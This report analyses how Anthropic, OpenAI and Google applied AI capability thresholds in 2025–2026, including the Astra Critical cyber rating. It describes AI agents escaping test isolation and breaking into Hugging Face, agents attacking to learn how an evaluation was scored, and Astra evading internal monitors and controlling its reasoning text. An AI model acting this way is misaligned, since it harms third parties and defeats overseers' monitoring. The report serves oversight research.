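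Google can reasonably use its own research as evidence when ruling out a capability. If engineers with the best access to a model have not sped up, other people probably haven't either. But Google gives no figure for its critical level, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had reached it even if they saw all of Google's internal data. Anthropic gives a figure, but outsiders can't see most of the data it depends on.

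### Why Anthropic stopped fixing tests in advance

Anthropic said that nobody could yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Its experience with Opus 4 supports this, since one test could no longer rule anything out and another gave a better model a lower score.

The second reason was about incentives. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a high threshold had been crossed, it would have had to introduce very expensive safeguards or stop development. GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare a crossing, which could leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk. The company should be more willing to declare a crossing if the consequences are less severe.

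Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and earlier versions of the policy had a clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Keeping that clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do, along with regular risk reports. But they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

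Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is much more critical. He objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its "strong argument" for safety is strong, and says a company can always persuade itself if enough depends on the answer. He relays another critic's argument that a company which can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would make it pause has shown that voluntary self-governance doesn't work. But he accepts that a government with the power to block releases could abuse it.

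Mowshowitz also wanted a threshold somewhere between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Mowshowitz's point seems the most useful of the criticisms, because such a threshold would restore an intermediate warning without requiring a pause.

Anthropic's record offers some support for the argument about incentives. The company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed it, when the safeguards were ready. According to Zinner, it then declared the AI research threshold met in November 2026, nine months after its own rule change made such a declaration less burdensome. But these are only two cases. The models had also become much more capable by November, so Anthropic might have made the same declaration under the old rules.

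### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next major assessment on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July, including an unreleased system called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

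On AI research, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had concluded the pace of progress had not doubled. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Tests of that kind had been central to the case for Opus 4 fifteen months earlier.

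The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Later claims concern how the models behave and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes.

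Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

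Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk is low because they thought today's models couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Every improvement in capability weakens that argument, whereas good safeguards might keep the risk low even with a more capable model. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

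METR had much more access for its next review, including a private version of the report and other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold" for AI research.

These two findings are compatible, because a model can reach a threshold for faster progress before new dangers exist. The threshold marks when those dangers could start to appear quickly. Still, METR's doubt about July concerned a threshold that Anthropic had just judged unmet. The table shows how the threshold and the evidence changed over 18 months.

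| Date | Threshold | Main evidence | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Replace an entry-level researcher | Automated tests and a survey of four staff | Not crossed |
| Early February 2026 | The same | More subjective assessments | Not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| August 2026 | Double the pace of AI progress | Estimated pace of progress | Not crossed, with less confidence |
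| November 2026 | The same, observed or expected | Expected acceleration | Crossed |

### What outsiders can check

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about AI research, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore have an independent opinion about the threshold, which is more credible than the company's word alone, but they can't reproduce the reasoning behind it.

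Company records are most convincing when they contain something the company would rather not admit. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Its tests in one field also weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covers an episode in which unrestricted AI agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These admissions are good evidence that the problems occurred, but they don't show how many others the company missed or left out.

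After the Opus 4 decision, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on a set of contractor chats that eventually numbered 133 million, The Next Web reported. The Opus 4 system card could describe the filters Anthropic had built, but not whether they would run everywhere over the following year. The model's test scores alone would not have revealed the gap.

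A mistake in one assessment can carry over into later ones. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic did not have to repeat its full tests for Claude Opus 4.1 because the model was not at least four times more capable in effective compute and six months of other improvements had not accumulated. Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily. In July 2026, it supported its assessment of Claude Opus 5 partly by pointing out that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Such comparisons save time and are usually sensible, but if Anthropic underestimated the first model, it will probably underestimate the second.

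Much of the public detail also comes from one company. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six may have run trials without publishing them. Critics can find more flaws when a company publishes its cut-offs and small sample sizes than when it publishes only a conclusion, so the number of known flaws is a poor guide to which company tests best.

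None of these records can show whether the safeguards prevented harm. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Records of attempted misuse could provide some evidence, but there are very few for biological weapons and many more for hacking.

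## Case records in cybersecurity

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with a biological weapon, because they can run an attack on a copy of a real program and see whether it works. Cybersecurity is also the first field in which OpenAI placed a model at Critical, its highest level. The company released that model, Astra, in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra.

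A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system has extra protections that make flaws harder to exploit. The definition gives no number for "many" and no minimum level of protection for "hardened".

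### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay the release.

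OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a model that has reached the Critical level. The company applied them to a model that only might have reached it. It had taken a similar precaution at the High level in biology a year earlier.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced wider changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also planned to revise the framework so that safeguards would cover both training and deployment. The post still said that Astra "may" be Critical, although Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI had already determined that it was. The difference matters because only a confirmed Critical rating obliges the company to halt development.

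OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in one post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

The formal finding therefore caused little of the delay, most of which came before it. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since it acted while the evidence was still uncertain. But the company also decided when its evidence was good enough to declare that the threshold had been crossed, and it made that declaration once the safeguards were ready.

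It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In August, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its September post dates the start of the two-week training pause to that incident.

### A perfect score on old flaws

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. All 41 flaws come from V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

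The score is less impressive than it looks because each model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. If all the flaws were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded in 56% of attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, because the flaws were already public. In one task, the model failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that instead. Recalling old flaws is a useful skill for an attacker, but it doesn't show that the model could attack something new.

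OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

The newer test is much better evidence of general skill, but its task still starts from a known flaw in a single piece of software. Neither version could show that Astra finds new flaws in "many" systems. The unreported flaws, which turned up by accident, are closer to what the definition describes.

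### Experts who were not allowed to help

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system kernel. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and web access. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but not suggest ideas or steer its work.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

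The security company Irregular ran further tests with less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successful attacks involved new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category.

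| Wording of the first condition | Closest evidence | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Attacks through unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Measured |
| "All severity levels" | Mostly serious flaws | Judged |
| "Many" | Two in-house targets and a range of products at Irregular | Judged |
| "Hardened" | Success on OpenAI's hardened targets, none on Irregular's fully hardened ones | Judged |
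| "Real-world critical systems" | Widely used software in a laboratory | Judged |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts set the goal and checked the result | Mostly measured |

The browser test shows that even the last phrase takes judgement to apply. Astra built both attacks without expert advice, but a person noticed the missing protections and gave it a new goal. An attacker without the expertise to notice them might have stopped with an attack that failed on ordinary computers. OpenAI's summary of its finding is also weaker than the definition, because it describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step".

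The term "hardened" is the most open to doubt. OpenAI and Irregular seem to have applied different standards for it, and Astra had not yet shown the ability under Irregular's stricter one. OpenAI's reading is still reasonable, because its targets were real products with serious defences.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. But it succeeded in only 52% of attempts at shorter tasks that tested evasion, which matters against a company that monitors for intruders. In its summary, OpenAI mentions only the ability to find and exploit flaws, so the rating seems to rest on the first condition.

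No published cut-off links these results to the rating. The system card gives an indicative threshold for each of four tests of Critical ability in biology but mentions none for the cyber tests. OpenAI's specialists decided that the evidence as a whole matched the definition, so a stricter reading of "many" or "hardened" in it could have left the same model at High.

### The limits on Astra's release

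At release, OpenAI made Astra widely available but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to network defenders through an access scheme called Daybreak Blue. The same model completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an attack on a flaw under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

Astra also refused 91.5% of cyber requests that testers had disguised to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because the test left out OpenAI's other defences, such as filters and account bans.

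OpenAI had to guard against harmful actions by Astra as well as misuse by customers. The company monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. However, Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and when testers told it to sabotage a task, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The release decision therefore depended partly on evidence that Astra would rarely try such things, and a test of hacking skill can't provide that evidence.

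### Gemini's long alert

More than a year before Astra, in the first half of 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's critical cyber level. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. It later reported that Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) were above the alert threshold but still below the critical level.

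The alert succeeded in prompting work on safeguards before Google thought they were necessary, but it could do so only once. When each new model is above the alert threshold, the alert no longer shows how much of the safety buffer is left. A second alert at a higher threshold would have been more informative than the same result three times.

Google also changed the definition of its critical level in September 2025. The earlier definition described a model that reduced the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The new one describes additional expected harm "at severe scale", so a model that made attacks ten times cheaper would meet it only if the expected additional harm were severe. We therefore can't treat the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as measuring distance to the same threshold.

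### Mythos Preview without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before others had similar models. Anthropic reported that the model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

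This seems at least as close to OpenAI's first Critical condition as the evidence on Astra does. But Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so it did not require the restriction. The company acted on its own assessment of what the model could do.

The case is evidence that a company can act cautiously without a formal threshold. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI later restricted access to a model that OpenAI rated Critical. A test score could also have been a poor trigger for restrictions by then, since Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran.

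The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what would end the restriction. With a written threshold, an outsider could have asked whether the model was still above it and whether new safeguards had made it safe to release. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model to everyone without violating the policy.

Keeping one model private also leaves only a limited time before other developers' models reach similar capabilities. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated company network, and models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI completed it within a few months.

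### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did harm while the company was still testing them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that an internal test would show their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. This contradicts the assumption behind thresholds tied to release, which is that the danger begins when other people get the model.

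METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 AI agents had joined it. Nobody had told them to attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Most cyber threat models describe a criminal or a state using an AI model to attack someone, but this case had no human attacker.

Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any of its models above High in cybersecurity. A model rated below Critical could therefore be tested with its refusals removed without triggering the framework's rules for dangerous models in development.

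OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had suitable defences but had not applied them to the test. It left them off because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. Eliciting a model's capabilities in this way makes a test more accurate but also more dangerous to run.

A test result also comes too late to trigger safeguards for the test that produced it, so the developer has to estimate the model's ability beforehand and choose precautions accordingly. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

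The damage was far below the harm thresholds in OpenAI's policies or California's law, but it shows that a model can cause harm outside the company before anyone has decided whether to release it. Meta has had a similar problem. It disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

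OpenAI later built a new test from the hardest tasks in the test behind the break-in, to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging, but it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

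### What OpenAI changed

By early December 2026, OpenAI had changed its practices more than its thresholds. It still used the *Preparedness Framework* in late September, when it rated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI made the first changes in August. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

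In late September, OpenAI called for structured safety arguments. These would move the decision from the release of a finished model to each large training run, where the July rules had left a gap. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. It also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

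These controls depend less on an accurate capability rating than the old rules did. If OpenAI trains a model offline whether or not it is rated Critical, underestimating the model's hacking ability does less damage. But OpenAI then has to apply expensive precautions to models that may not need them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors could help with judgements such as what "hardened" means, if they see the evidence before a rating is final.

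It is less clear how the company's internal process has changed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The dispute matters because the Astra rating relied heavily on specialists' judgement.

OpenAI now wants other developers to accept common limits too. Its proposal, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would require them to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the limit lies or how a developer would pass the check.

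### How much warning there was

OpenAI's record makes it possible to date each step from the first warning about High to the release of a Critical model.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI warns that new models could reach High | |
| February 2026 | It treats a model as High for the first time | About two months |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical | About six months |
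| 1 September | It judges that Astra is Critical | 25 days |
| 3 September | It releases Astra | 2 days |

The first warning came after OpenAI's models improved from 27% on a set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company then began planning as though every new model could reach High.

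OpenAI could not get a similar warning about Critical from the same tests, because they had become saturated by the time it assessed Astra, and it retired them. It had switched to harder tests, but it had no single scale on which to track its models from High to Critical and estimate when they would reach Critical.

In the 25 days between "cannot rule out" and Critical, OpenAI mostly gathered more evidence about what Astra could already do, so the interval doesn't measure how fast the model improved. A developer can't count on such a period to prepare safeguards, because the model may have been Critical from the start.

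The first High rating gave OpenAI six months of useful warning. It strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release during that time, so it could adapt them for Astra in less than four weeks. A company that had waited until it could no longer rule out Critical would have had to build its safeguards from scratch or hold the model back for much longer.

OpenAI's six months is also only one observation. Google's alert lasted at least eight months without a model reaching the critical level, though Google defined that level differently. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during those six months, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Safeguards against harmful actions by the models themselves were already needed then, so a developer that waits for the Critical level to introduce them will be too late.
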